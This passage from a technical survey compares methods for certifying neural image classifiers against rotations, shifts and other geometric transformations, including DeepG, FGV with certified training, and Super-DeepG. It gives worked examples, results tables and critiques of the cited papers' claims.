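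Certifying 46 degrees in one direction, at half a degree per run, takes 92 runs and 9,200 slices. The results are hard to compare with DeepG's because the networks and interpolation rules differ, and because an average angle isn't enough to work out how many images are safe up to 30 degrees. Mohapatra and colleagues tested against random targeted attacks, which try to change the answer to one randomly chosen wrong class. If their certificates likewise exclude only that class, the task was easier than excluding all nine wrong classes. They describe their method as more general and efficient than DeepG, but they didn't run the two on the same task.

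### Is it new for rotation and translation?

Fischer and colleagues consider Semantify-NN's approach to rotation similar to that of Singh and colleagues, and its treatment of translation equivalent to the enumeration used by Pei and colleagues.

Mohapatra and colleagues are plainly right about translation. They consider only shifts by whole pixels, of which there are finitely many, and classify the shifted images one at a time, without a transformation layer. On average, it took a shift of about 4 to 5.5 pixels to fool the MNIST networks and 2.8 to 4.5 pixels to fool the CIFAR-10 networks. The checks took 0.4 to 1.4 seconds per image. Like VeriVis, this method gives a definite answer but doesn't cover shifts by a fraction of a pixel.

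The objection about rotation is only partly fair. Both methods use the same interpolation rule and the same general plan of slicing the angle and passing linear bounds through the network. But Singh and colleagues lose the connection between the pixels when they merge the slices into a box, whereas implicit splitting keeps much of it. Mohapatra and colleagues report an average improvement of 50 to 100%, although their rotation tables don't include results from running the older method.

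Their theorem about averages could have given them a stronger result for translation. When an image shifts by a fraction of a pixel, every preimage lies at the same position within its cell, so the four bilinear weights are the same for the whole image. The shifted image is therefore a weighted average of four whole-pixel shifts. If a single run certifies those four images together, it also certifies every bilinear shift in between. Checking the four separately, as enumeration does, wouldn't be enough. The shortcut doesn't work for rotation because each pixel has its own weights.

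### Binary variables for the transformation

Kouvaros and Lomuscio wanted completeness, and in 2018 they had already placed transformations before the classifier as additional layers. They wrote the layers and the network together as one mixed-integer linear program. Each allowed whole-pixel shift d has a binary variable δ_d, and these variables must add up to 1, so the solver has to choose a single shift. An output pixel then has the value

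Σ δ_d · (original pixel value that shift d moves there).

The original pixel values are constants, which keeps the formula linear. Shifts of up to three pixels in each direction need 49 binary variables, and shifts of up to nine pixels need 361. Enlarging or shrinking the image by a whole factor can be encoded the same way, and changes to contrast and brightness are already linear. Kouvaros and Lomuscio prove that the classifier is robust to the encoded transformations if and only if the program has no solution. Any solution gives a shift that fools the network.

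Surprisingly, the solver finished more often when the range of shifts was wider. With a limit of 200 seconds, it finished on 5 of 100 digits for shifts of up to one pixel, 63 for up to three pixels and 90 for up to nine. Kouvaros and Lomuscio suspect that optimisations inside the solver apply only in some cases. A simpler explanation may be that a wider range contains more shifts that fool the network, and the solver can stop as soon as it finds one. This fits the results, since the network was not robust on any of the digits that the solver finished.

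Whole-pixel shifts of up to one pixel produce only nine images, and running the classifier on each would check them all almost immediately. Binary variables are useful only if something continuous also varies, such as the brightness or a position between two pixels. But exact interpolation needed too many binary variables, so Kouvaros and Lomuscio instead used a ball of pixel changes, which they add as a perturbation layer with just two inequalities per pixel.

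They present this as a stronger guarantee because a large enough radius covers every interpolation rule. But it brings back the problems of the ball, which needs a large radius and lets the pixels vary independently. Verification is also no longer complete, because a solution may be an image that no interpolation produces.

The same program can represent bilinear shifts more tightly. If the variables δ_d of four neighbouring shifts can take any values from 0 to 1 that add up to 1, the formula yields all the weighted averages of those four images, including every bilinear shift between them. This set also includes some blends that bilinear interpolation never produces, such as an equal mixture of two diagonally opposite shifts, but it has three dimensions rather than 784. For rotation, Kouvaros and Lomuscio later abandoned exact encoding and worked with Batten on piecewise-linear bounds.

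### Every image, but one angle

VHAGaR, the verifier introduced in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, 2024), does include bilinear rotation in a mixed-integer program, but only for a fixed angle. It considers all possible images instead of a particular one, and searches for the smallest confidence above which a given transformation never changes the network's answer. Confidence here is the score of the network's chosen class minus the highest score of any other class.

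The program contains two copies of the classifier, one for the unknown image and one for its transformed version, and a constraint links their inputs. For rotation, each pixel of the second image must equal the bilinear interpolation of pixels in the first. At a fixed angle the interpolation weights are constants, so this constraint is linear in the unknown pixels. Over a range of angles, the weights would also be unknown. The constraint would then multiply weights by pixels, and the weights would depend on sines and cosines of the angle.

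Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen define rotation for a range of angles, but their implementation accepts only a single angle because, they say, the rotation algorithm is complex. VHAGaR's rotation result therefore covers infinitely many images at one angle, while the methods in the earlier sections certify a single image over a range of angles.

### A runway camera built from ReLUs

Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022) took the idea of transformation layers furthest in *NNLander-VeriF*. They wanted to verify a neural network that lands an aircraft using a camera image of the runway, so they encoded how the image depends on the aircraft's position and pitch as ReLU layers with weights set by hand.

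A camera divides by distance, and turning it involves sines and cosines, none of which ReLUs can represent exactly. Santa Cruz and Shoukry get around this by changing the input. Instead of the aircraft's position, the layers receive the places where the two ends of a runway line appear in the image, (ζ₁, ζ₂) and (ζ₃, ζ₄), along with a fifth number,

ζ₅ = ζ₁ζ₄ − ζ₂ζ₃.

All the difficult functions are now in the conversion from position to these coordinates, which happens outside the network.

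The image is black and white, and a pixel should light up if the runway line crosses one of its four edges. A standard test for whether two line segments cross computes four numbers and compares their signs. With ζ₅ available, all four are linear in the inputs. Two numbers a and b have the same sign when

|a + b| − |a| − |b| = 0,

and an absolute value is the sum of two ReLUs, max(x, 0) + max(−x, 0). Combining the tests for the four edges takes a few more ReLUs. The total is 68 per pixel for each runway line.

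For an image of 16 by 16 pixels, this takes 17,408 neurons per line, or 34,816 for both edges of the runway, compared with 256 in the landing network. Santa Cruz and Shoukry divide the input space into 16³ = 4,096 regions and check each one with PeregriNN, a verifier for ReLU networks. Each region took 76 seconds on average, so checking them all one after another would take about three and a half days. The overall method is sound but not complete.

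The encoding is also inexact. A region is a box in the new coordinates, and a box that lets all five vary independently contains combinations that no runway line produces, because ζ₅ doesn't match the other four. Santa Cruz and Shoukry also state that the layers generate the same images as the camera model, but this can't be strictly true for every position, because the output of a ReLU network changes continuously with its input, whereas a black-and-white pixel jumps from 0 to 1.

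They also acknowledge that the model does not account for noise in the image and scales badly with the number of pixels. Estornell and colleagues add that it allows only one kind of change to the scene, a rotation combined with a translation. The camera model also relies on the runway being two straight lines, and a photograph or a handwritten digit cannot be described that way.

### Branching on sines and products

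Recent verifiers have made the layer approach more promising because they can tighten the pair of lines that bound a nonlinear function. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes GenBaB, which starts with linear bounds and refines them only if the proof fails. It picks a neuron that feeds a nonlinear function, splits that neuron's range in two, and fits new lines on each side.

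The obvious place to cut a ReLU is at 0, because the function is straight on either side, but a sine has no such point. GenBaB therefore computes in advance, for many possible ranges, which cut leaves the smallest total area between the bounding lines, and stores the results in a table. It also handles multiplication and division. On a network with four layers of 100 sine neurons, branching raised the share of verified cases from 4% to 60%.

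GenBaB is now part of α,β-CROWN, a successor to CROWN. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN took first place among thirteen tools. It supports trigonometric functions and general calculations as well as standard networks. A bilinear rotation layer consists of sines, cosines, products and ReLUs, so α,β-CROWN could in principle handle one without modification.

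Nobody seems to have published such a test. Shi and colleagues applied GenBaB to language-style networks, image transformers and a problem from electrical power grids, but not to geometric transformations. The 2026 competition included a benchmark on camera motion, MetaRoom, but it gives verifiers precomputed lower and upper bounds for each pixel instead of encoding the camera's geometry as layers.

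It is unclear whether branching inside a rotation layer would help. An MNIST image has 784 output pixels with up to four bilinear weights each, so the layer contains about 3,000 weights that all depend on the same angle. Splitting the range of one weight tightens the bounds on only one pixel, while halving the range of angles tightens the bounds on all of them and requires no special techniques. Branching may be more useful in the classifier after the layer, where different ReLUs are hard to bound at different angles.

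## Fast interval verification and training for certifiability

DeepG, PWL and the transformation layers are all designed to tighten the enclosure. Yang and colleagues returned to constant intervals, the loosest enclosure. To compensate, they built a verifier, FGV (Fast Geometric Verifier), that is fast enough to split the parameter range into thousands of pieces. They also run FGV during training, a method called CGT (Certified Geometric Training), which makes the network itself easier to certify with intervals.

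### One formula for every pixel

A graphics processor is fast when it performs the same calculation on many numbers at once. Interval methods that follow each preimage through its interpolation regions don't suit it, because every pixel passes through different regions. FGV avoids the regions by summing over the whole original image, with the same weights as a bilinear transformation layer:

value = Σ p(k, l) · max(0, 1 − |k − u|) · max(0, 1 − |l − v|).

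Here (u, v) is the preimage, and (k, l) runs over all the original pixels. If u and v are intervals, the formula gives an interval for each weight and then for the output pixel.

An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so there are 614,656 weights, one for each pair of output and original pixels. Almost all of them are zero, because an original pixel contributes only if it lies within one unit of the output pixel's preimage both horizontally and vertically. Over a narrow sub-range, about four weights per output pixel remain, or half a percent of the total. FGV computes all the weights in parallel, discards the zeros, and lists the rest with the position of the original pixel that each one multiplies. It also records how many weights belong to each output pixel, so it can add up the right products.

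The weights depend on the sub-range and the image size, but not on the pixel values. FGV therefore computes them once per sub-range and reuses them for a whole batch of images. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, the batch is all 10,000 test images.

Yang and colleagues give the example of a 3×3 image scaled up or down by up to 2%. The top left pixel has the value 0.55, its two direct neighbours have 0.50 and 0.53, and the centre pixel has 0.49. The weight of the top left pixel lies in [0.96, 1], the weights of its direct neighbours in [0, 0.02], and that of the centre pixel in [0, 0.0004]. Multiplying each value by its weight interval and adding the results gives the interval [0.53, 0.57] for the top left pixel after scaling.

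The lower limit is correct, because shrinking the image blends in some black from outside the frame. The upper limit is too high, since no weighted average of these pixels can exceed 0.55. This happens because interval arithmetic lets all four weights take their largest values at once, and these add up to 1.04. Singh and colleagues' check that values stay between the darkest and brightest pixels would have removed the excess, but FGV leaves it in.

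FGV then passes the intervals through the network. For a weighted sum, it computes the new midpoint from the old midpoints, and the new half-width by multiplying the old half-widths by the absolute values of the weights. For a ReLU, it applies the function to both ends of the interval. The proof succeeds if the lower limit of the correct class's score is above the upper limit of every other class's score. This test is stricter than DeepPoly's, which can bound the difference between two scores even when their ranges overlap.

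### Thousands of narrow boxes

Halving the sub-range roughly halves the width of the intervals, so FGV needs many sub-ranges. For MNIST rotations of up to 30 degrees, Yang and colleagues used 240 sub-ranges of a quarter of a degree each, while DeepG used ten. FGV's pixel intervals were 0.010 wide on average and 0.124 at most. Shifts of up to two pixels in both directions required 6,400 boxes.

CIFAR-10 needed far narrower sub-ranges. Cohen and colleagues list a width of 0.0002 degrees for rotations of up to 10 degrees, which makes 100,000 boxes per image. Within each sub-range, even the preimage of a corner pixel moves by less than a ten-thousandth of a pixel, and the average interval is only 0.00005 wide.

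This is practical only because each box takes so little time to check. FGV checked all 240 sub-ranges for all 10,000 MNIST test digits, or 2.4 million boxes, in about four and a half seconds.

Training also needs this speed. Semantify-NN's program took 33 seconds to compute interval bounds for one batch of 256 rotated digits, so one pass through the 60,000 training digits would take more than two hours. FGV took 0.003 seconds per batch, and a full pass of CGT training took 3.5 seconds. Yang and colleagues also ran FGV on a CPU, one image at a time, and found it 135 times faster than Semantify-NN. The remaining speedup, a factor of about 80, presumably comes mostly from using a GPU and sharing the weights within a batch.

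### Training on random sub-ranges

Training usually minimises a loss, a number that is large when the network scores the correct class low relative to the others. CGT adds a second loss computed from worst-case scores, which are the lower limit of the correct class's interval and the upper limits of the other classes' intervals.

Ideally, the second loss would cover every sub-range of every training image, but this would take far too long. CGT instead draws one parameter value κ at random from the whole range for each batch and places a small sub-range S = [κ − ν, κ + ν] around it. The loss for an image is

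λ · ℓ(f(g(κ))) + (1 − λ) · ℓ(f̂(g(S))),

where ℓ is the usual classification loss, f̂ gives the worst-case scores, and λ sets the balance between them. Over many batches, the random sub-ranges cover the whole parameter range.

For example, suppose the network scores the correct class 2.5 and the only other class 1.75 at the drawn angle. The usual loss is ln(1 + e^(1.75−2.5)), or 0.39. Over the sub-range, suppose the correct class's score lies in [2, 3] and the other's in [1, 2.5]. The worst-case scores are then 2 and 2.5, for a loss of 0.97. With λ at 0.5, the total is 0.68. Training can reduce the worst-case part by moving the two scores apart or by making their intervals narrower.

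Yang and colleagues start with the usual loss alone, then gradually lower λ from 1 to 0.5 while increasing ν from 0 to its final size.

The final size of the training sub-ranges controls the trade-off between accuracy and certified rate. For CIFAR-10 images under rotations of up to 2 degrees and shearing of up to 2%, Yang and colleagues trained five networks and certified them all with the same sub-ranges. When the training sub-ranges were the same size as the certification sub-ranges, the network classified 73.5% of the images correctly and FGV certified 45.6%. Doubling the training sub-ranges raised the certified rate to 51.0% and lowered the accuracy to 70.1%. Tripling them lowered the accuracy to 66.6% and did not raise the certified rate further.

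To find a starting value for ν, Yang and colleagues measure the widest pixel interval in each training image and match the average to the ball sizes common in training against pixel noise. This takes less than a minute and needs no training. The rule worked well for MNIST, but for CIFAR-10 rotations the final intervals were at most about 0.0009 wide, roughly an eighteenth of the smallest size the rule recommends.

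### Results against DeepG

The main comparison covers seven of DeepG's tests and uses the same network architectures. The DeepG results are for networks trained with PGD on transformed images, and the FGV results are for networks trained with CGT. Percentages are out of all test images, of which there are 100 for DeepG's certified rates and 10,000 for everything else.

| Images | Largest transformation | Accuracy, PGD | Certified, DeepG | Accuracy, CGT | Certified, FGV | Time per image, DeepG | Time per image, FGV |
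|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST | Rotation 30° | 99.1 | 86.0 | 99.1 | 94.2 | 19 s | 0.00045 s |
| MNIST | Translation 2 pixels in each direction | 99.1 | 77.0 | 99.2 | 89.8 | 368 s | 0.009 s |
| MNIST | Scaling 5%, rotation 5°, contrast 5%, brightness 0.01 | 99.3 | 34.0 | 99.1 | 92.6 | 155 s | 0.005 s |
| MNIST | Shearing 2%, rotation 2°, scaling 2%, contrast 2%, brightness 0.001 | 99.2 | 72.0 | 99.1 | 96.3 | 72 s | 0.024 s |
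| CIFAR-10 | Rotation 10° | 71.2 | 65.0 | 80.5 | 63.2 | 78 s | 0.47 s |
| CIFAR-10 | Rotation 2°, shearing 2% | 68.5 | 39.0 | 70.1 | 51.0 | 19 s | 0.26 s |
| CIFAR-10 | Scaling 1%, rotation 1°, contrast 1%, brightness 0.001 | 73.2 | 43.0 | 71.3 | 42.3 | 163 s | 2.7 s |

On MNIST, FGV certified more images in every test, with the largest gain for the combination of scaling, rotation, contrast and brightness. On CIFAR-10, the certified rates were similar in two of the three tests. For rotation, the CGT network was clearly more accurate, but FGV certified a smaller share of the images that network classified correctly.

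The claim that FGV is 60 to 42,600 times faster than earlier verifiers comes from the last two columns. DeepG and FGV ran on the same machine, but DeepG used its CPU and FGV used its GPU. They also checked different networks. The figures therefore compare two complete approaches and do not show how much faster FGV would reach the same answer on a given network.

Yang and colleagues also applied CGT to TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. Their larger network, a WideResNet, had an accuracy of 32.2%. FGV certified 17.4% of all images against rotations of up to 5 degrees, taking one second per image. No deterministic verifier had previously certified geometric robustness on a dataset larger than CIFAR-10.

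### Why the shape of the training boxes matters

To isolate the effect of the training method, Yang and colleagues trained networks in four ways and certified all of them with FGV. One method also trains on intervals but uses a ball, which gives every pixel an interval of the same width around its value in the transformed image.

| Training | MNIST accuracy | Certified, translation 2 pixels | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Certified, rotation 10° |
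|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Transformed images only | 99.4% | 0% | 83.7% | 0.04% |
| PGD and transformed images | 99.4% | 0% | 76.7% | 38.8% |
| Interval balls and transformed images | 98.5% | 82.6% | 62.2% | 46.4% |
| CGT | 99.2% | 89.8% | 80.5% | 63.2% |

CGT lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 3.2 percentage points, while training on balls lowered it by 21.5. The ball gave every CIFAR-10 pixel an interval about 0.016 wide, while CGT's intervals averaged 0.0003. Training on balls thus made the network tolerate changes about sixty times larger than necessary. On MNIST, the ball was too wide for most pixels and too narrow for those on the edges of strokes, where a shift changes the values most.

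### Steering angles

CGT also works for networks that predict a number instead of a class. These networks have no rival class, so the worst-case loss is the average of the squared errors at the two ends of the output interval.

Yang and colleagues tested this on a driving dataset from Udacity. The network receives a colour image of the road, 66 by 200 pixels, and predicts the steering angle. They bounded the prediction for rotations of up to 2 degrees. FGV split this range into 4,000 pieces and combined the output intervals for those pieces into one interval per image, in about 0.11 seconds. The certified error below is the average error at the lower or the upper end of that interval, whichever is larger.

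| Training | Average error | Certified error | Average width of the certified range |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Rotated images | 6.07° | 97.56° | 180° |
| Rotated images and dropout | 4.85° | 96.65° | 178° |
| CGT | 5.36° | 8.05° | 5.43° |

Dropout switches off random neurons during training to keep the network from memorising its examples. CGT seems to have a similar effect, since it also lowered the ordinary error.

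Rotating the image by up to 2 degrees keeps the CGT network's predicted steering angle within a certified range that is 5.4 degrees wide on average. For the other two networks, the certified range covers nearly every possible steering angle, from −90 to 90 degrees. Their predictions may change much less than this, because FGV can produce very loose bounds for networks without interval training. Yang and colleagues report no attacks that would show how much the predictions actually change.

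### How much depends on the network

Two networks can compute the same function but get different interval bounds. Suppose one network outputs its input x, while another computes 3x and 2x in separate neurons and subtracts the second from the first. If x lies between 0 and 0.1, the first network gets the interval [0, 0.1]. The second gets [0, 0.3] − [0, 0.2] = [−0.2, 0.3], which is five times as wide. A loss based on intervals penalises the second network even though it is just as accurate.

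Research on pixel noise confirms this effect. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) reports that interval bounds start very loose and tighten during training. On the trained networks, they give nearly the same verified error rates as a much more exact solver. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) finds that training methods that don't use interval bounds do not tighten them.

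FGV's success on CGT networks is therefore no evidence that it is tight in general. It certified none of the digits against two-pixel shifts on the network trained with PGD and transformed images, whereas Balunović and colleagues had certified 77% on a network with the same design and similar training. Cohen and colleagues also found that FGV levelled off at 23% on DeepG's CIFAR-10 network for rotation, where linear bounds reached 65%.

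The certificates for CGT networks are still valid, because a sound proof holds however the network was trained. Cohen and colleagues used linear bounds and much wider sub-ranges to confirm nearly the same certified rates for two of these networks.

Yang and colleagues conclude that training a network for certifiability and verifying it with a fast, loose verifier works better than applying precise bounds to a network without such training. Their comparison with DeepG supports this only in part, because it changes the network, the verifier and how finely the range is split at once. When Cohen and colleagues ran DeepG with narrower sub-ranges, it certified 98 of 100 digits against rotation on the PGD network, compared with 94.2% for FGV on the CGT network.

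*Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) gives a similar warning for pixel noise. In one of its tests, two networks had identical certified rates under a verifier that was not used to train either of them. The paper concludes that a single verifier is not enough to judge robustness.

### Training on pixel noise instead

Jiang, Cheung and Singh (2024), in *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training*, used FGV on networks trained with intervals but never on geometric boxes. Some were trained on balls in the maximum norm, and the others on Euclidean balls, which limit the total size of the change over all pixels. The table compares their certified rates with those of CGT, though the networks have different architectures.

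| Images | Largest transformation | Maximum-norm balls | Euclidean balls | CGT |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST | Rotation 30° | 54.6% | 0.0% | 94.2% |
| MNIST | Translation 2 pixels in each direction | 20.9% | 0.0% | 89.8% |
| MNIST | Shearing, rotation, scaling and contrast 2 (% or °), brightness 0.001 | 95.6% | 0.0% | 96.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Rotation 10° | 27.8% | 36.6% | 63.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Rotation 2°, shearing 2% | 33.2% | 0.0% | 51.0% |

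For small combined transformations of digits, training on maximum-norm balls did almost as well as CGT. For large shifts it did much worse, probably because these networks had not seen shifted digits in training.

In the CIFAR-10 results for Euclidean balls, FGV certified 36.6% of the images against rotations of up to 10 degrees, but none against rotations of up to 2 degrees combined with shearing that moves no pixel by more than a third of a pixel. With Yang and colleagues' sub-ranges, the pixel intervals are about 84 times wider in the test with shearing, which probably explains the apparent contradiction. The zero rate may therefore reflect coarse splitting more than a fragile network.

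Training on wider boxes can also make a network easier to certify. Jiang and colleagues used α,β-CROWN to test CGT networks against independent pixel changes of up to 2/255. It certified 1.6% of the images for the network trained on 10-degree rotations and 32.2% for the one trained on rotation with shearing, whose training intervals were more than thirty times wider. This agrees with *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, which found that the tightness of a network's bounds depends mainly on the size of the regions used in training.

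### Certified training since CGT

Knowing the transformation in advance also helps without interval training. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) compares training methods on sheared MNIST digits. For the larger of two shearing ranges, the certified rate was 62.4% after ordinary training and 86.6% after training with MDA, a method that accounts for the expected transformation. Both rates are shares of 500 correctly classified images, and accuracy on unchanged digits differed by less than one percentage point.

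Most recent progress in certified training deals with perturbations that change each pixel independently. Jiang and colleagues describe SABR, which searches the ball of allowed images for one on which the network performs badly and computes interval bounds only for a small box around it. CGT also trains on small boxes but places them at random. It could instead search for the angles at which the network performs worst, similar to SABR's search for images.

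*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) adds a teacher network to certified training, again for balls of pixel changes. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) notes that even in this simpler setting, the best certified networks balance accuracy and robustness less well than networks trained only to withstand attacks.

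## Closed-form linear bounds on a GPU, and how finely to split the range

FGV is fast because it uses constant intervals, which work well mainly on networks trained for them. DeepG's linear bounds are much tighter, but computing them takes a linear program and a branch-and-bound search for every pixel. Super-DeepG, which Cohen and colleagues published in April 2026, replaces the linear program with a formula and the search with a fixed grid of evaluations.

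Both changes are meant to make the calculation suit a graphics processor. In a branch-and-bound search, each step depends on the result of the step before, and neighbouring pixels may need different numbers of steps in different parts of the sub-range. Super-DeepG performs the same operations in the same order for every pixel, so it can process all the pixels at once.

### The best line through each sample

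Let θ₁, …, θ_P be the sampled angles and g₁, …, g_P the pixel's values at those angles. As in DeepG's first step, the task is to find the lower line Aθ + B that stays at or below every sample and has the smallest average gap,

(1/P) · Σ (g_k − Aθ_k − B).

The best line touches at least one sample, because otherwise it could move up. It is therefore enough to find the best line through each sample and compare the P results. A line through sample p has the form g_p + A(θ − θ_p), which leaves only the slope A to choose. Every other sample k limits this slope, because the line must not pass above it:

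A(θ_k − θ_p) ≤ g_k − g_p.

The straight line from sample p to sample k has slope s_k = (g_k − g_p)/(θ_k − θ_p). If sample k lies to the right of sample p, dividing by θ_k − θ_p gives A ≤ s_k. If it lies to the left, the divisor is negative, so the inequality reverses to A ≥ s_k. A must therefore be at least the largest s_k on the left and at most the smallest s_k on the right. If the lower limit exceeds the upper one, no line through sample p stays below all the other samples, and Super-DeepG discards sample p.

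The average gap determines which of the remaining slopes is best. With θ̄ for the average sampled angle and ḡ for the average value, the gap is

ḡ − g_p − A(θ̄ − θ_p).

If sample p lies to the left of the average angle, a larger A reduces the gap, so the best slope is the smallest s_k among the samples to the right of p. If p lies to the right of the average, a smaller A reduces the gap, so the best slope is the largest s_k among the samples to the left of p. Either way, the line turns about p until it touches a second sample.

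Cohen and colleagues print these two cases the wrong way round. Taken literally, their rule would give the worst of the permitted slopes, and no finite slope for the first and last samples. The mistake is probably only in the printed formula, since their program matches DeepG's certified rates. If the program did contain it, the bounds would be looser but still sound, because the later correction works for any line.

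The five samples from the DeepG example make a good test. Their average angle is 0.38.

| Angle φ | Pixel value | Slope must be at least | Slope must be at most | Best slope |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 0.1 | 0.98 | no limit | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| 0.2 | 0.97 | −0.10 | −1.06 | none |
| 0.4 | 0.92 | −0.20 | −1.60 | none |
| 0.5 | 0.79 | −0.48 | −1.75 | none |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | −0.90 | no limit | −0.90 |

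The three middle samples drop out. The first and last samples give the same line, 1.07 − 0.90φ, which is also the linear program's solution.

For an upper line, all the inequalities reverse, and the same samples show why the order of the cases matters. An upper line through the sample at 0.4 can have any slope from −1.30 to −0.25. The sample lies just to the right of the average angle, so the larger slope, −0.25, is better. It gives the line 1.02 − 0.25φ, with an average gap of 0.105, compared with 0.126 for a slope of −1.30.

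With two parameters the bound is a plane, and some optimal plane touches three samples. With d parameters, the number of samples is d + 1. For every set of that size, Super-DeepG solves a small system of equations to find the plane through the samples, and discards the plane if it passes above any other sample. Ten samples give 120 sets for two parameters and 252 for four, while 1,000 samples would give 166 million and about 8 trillion.

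The method therefore depends on a few samples being enough. Cohen and colleagues found that ten were enough for rotation, where the line has only two unknowns. A bound in four parameters has five unknowns, so ten samples might fit it less well.

### A uniform mesh instead of a search

The line may still rise above the curve between the samples. To correct this, Super-DeepG cuts the sub-range into N equal cells and calculates the gap between curve and line at the centre of each. If the sub-range has width W and the gap changes by at most L per unit of angle, the Lipschitz bound that DeepG applies to its boxes gives, everywhere in the sub-range,

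gap ≥ (smallest gap at a centre) − L·W/(2N).

The right-hand side is zero or negative because the line touches the curve at a sample. Moving the line down by the absolute value of the right-hand side makes it a sound lower bound.

The last term is the allowance for what may happen between the centres. To keep it within DeepG's tolerance ε, the mesh needs

N ≥ L·W/(2ε).

For pixel (5, 1) in the DeepG example, the mesh needs 112 cells. DeepG's search could skip most of them, but Super-DeepG evaluates all 112 in one pass. Using too few cells would make the bound looser, but it would still be sound.

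For MNIST rotations, Cohen and colleagues found a largest slope limit of 29 per radian over all the pixels in the test images. With sub-ranges of 1 degree and a tolerance of 0.001, each sub-range needs about 250 cells. Covering rotations of up to 30 degrees either way takes 60 sub-ranges and about 12 million pixel evaluations per digit, which is little work for a graphics processor.

The slope limits come from code that Batten and colleagues wrote for PWL. Super-DeepG calculates a separate limit for each cell. In most cells the curve is flatter than at its steepest point, so the final shift is usually smaller than the formula gives.

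### A layer that contains finished bounds

Cohen and colleagues built Super-DeepG into auto_LiRPA, a library that carries linear bounds through neural networks. The user puts a custom layer, which takes the angle as input and outputs the rotated image, in front of the classifier. This layer resembles Semantify-NN's transformation layers, but it gives the verifier one pair of linear bounds for each pixel, so the verifier doesn't have to bound the sines, products and distances inside.

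From there, CROWN propagates the bounds on the class scores back through the network to the angle. The other option is CROWN-IBP, a variant that needs less computation and uses interval bounds for the intermediate neurons.

### The same proofs as DeepG, in less time

Cohen and colleagues compared the two programs on networks from the DeepG study, using the first 100 test images. The percentages below are out of all 100 images.

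| Images | Largest transformation | Sub-range width | Accuracy | Certified, DeepG | Certified, Super-DeepG | Time per image, DeepG | Time per image, Super-DeepG |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST | Rotation 30° | 1° | 98% | 98% | 98% | 210.72 s | 0.40 s |
| MNIST | Rotation 30° | 6° | 98% | 86% | 86% | 48.38 s | 1.14 s |
| MNIST | Scaling 2% | 4% | 100% | 98% | 99% | 4.25 s | 0.16 s |
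| MNIST | Shearing 2% | 4% | 100% | 98% | 100% | 4.30 s | 0.16 s |
| MNIST | Translation 1 pixel in each direction | 0.2 pixels | 99% | 98% | 98% | 460.93 s | 1.34 s |
| CIFAR-10 | Rotation 10° | 1° | 74% | 65% | 65% | 2,389.70 s | 7.58 s |
| CIFAR-10 | Scaling 1% | 1% | 79% | 69% | 75% | 248.13 s | 0.83 s |
| CIFAR-10 | Shearing 2% | 2% | 72% | 69% | 69% | 278.29 s | 0.71 s |

Super-DeepG certified at least as many images as DeepG in every test. For MNIST rotations in 1-degree steps, both programs certified every digit that the network classified correctly. The largest difference was six images, for CIFAR-10 scaling. The separate slope limits for each cell or differences between the two verifiers may explain that difference, but the experiment doesn't isolate their effects.

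Super-DeepG was about 527 times faster than DeepG in the first row of the table and 315 times faster on the CIFAR-10 rotation, but the two ran on different hardware. Super-DeepG ran on a Tesla V100 graphics card, while DeepG, which cannot compute its bounds on a graphics card, ran on an older 20-core Xeon processor. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that DeepG took longer on their machine than in the original study, and attribute this to the processor and to running the program inside a software container.

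A second set of DeepG timings suggests how much this matters. Yang and colleagues ran DeepG on a newer processor and certified the same 86% of digits and 65% of CIFAR-10 images against rotation, in 19 and 78 seconds per image. Super-DeepG, at 1.14 and 7.58 seconds, is about 17 and 10 times faster than that. Part of the difference may come from the settings, since the two groups may not have used the same tolerance or number of samples.

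Super-DeepG can also run faster with fewer samples. Reducing the number from 1,000 to 10 cut the CIFAR-10 rotation test from 7.58 to 1.90 seconds and the MNIST test with 6-degree sub-ranges from 1.14 to 0.13 seconds, without changing either certified rate.

### More sub-ranges or more pieces

In the first two rows of the table, going from 6-degree to 1-degree sub-ranges raised the certified rate from 86% to 98% for both programs. DeepG could have reached 98% without a new algorithm, at a little over four times the running time.

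Batten and colleagues had preferred more pieces to more sub-ranges, because the additional runs of the verifier can be "hugely time consuming". The MNIST rotation test allows a comparison:

| Method | Sub-range width | Samples | Cells | Certified | Time per image |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PWL with VENUS | 6° | – | – | 91% | 28.3 s |
| Super-DeepG | 6° | 1,000 | 14,500 | 86% | 1.14 s |
| Super-DeepG | 1° | 1,000 | 14,500 | 98% | 8.54 s |
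| Super-DeepG | 1° | 10 | 250 | 98% | 0.40 s |

Cohen and colleagues could not run PWL because of the solver it requires, so its row contains the published result, converted to a share of all 100 images. The sub-range width in that row is also uncertain. Batten and colleagues describe their test as ten sub-problems of 3 degrees, which would cover only 30 degrees. Cohen and colleagues read it as ten sub-ranges of 6 degrees, which fits the full range from −30 to 30. If PWL covered only half that range, its task was easier.

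With 6-degree sub-ranges, PWL certifies five more digits than Super-DeepG. But narrower sub-ranges tighten the bounds far more than a second piece does. On the smooth chequerboard curve used earlier, a second lower piece reduced the enclosed area by a quarter, whereas cutting a range into six brings the bounding lines about 36 times closer together wherever the curve is smooth. Cutting the range also narrows each neuron's input range, so fewer ReLU inputs can change sign and the verifier loses less precision inside the network. PWL relies on VENUS to limit that loss, which takes much more time.

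The deciding factor is the time each sub-range takes. PWL takes about 2.8 seconds, including the bounds and the verifier, and Super-DeepG takes about 0.007 seconds. The objection to splitting holds for a verifier like VENUS, but it is weak for CROWN on a graphics card with a small network. It could be stronger for larger networks. In the 2019 DeepG study, the verifier took minutes per image on the residual networks, and Cohen and colleagues did not test Super-DeepG on those.

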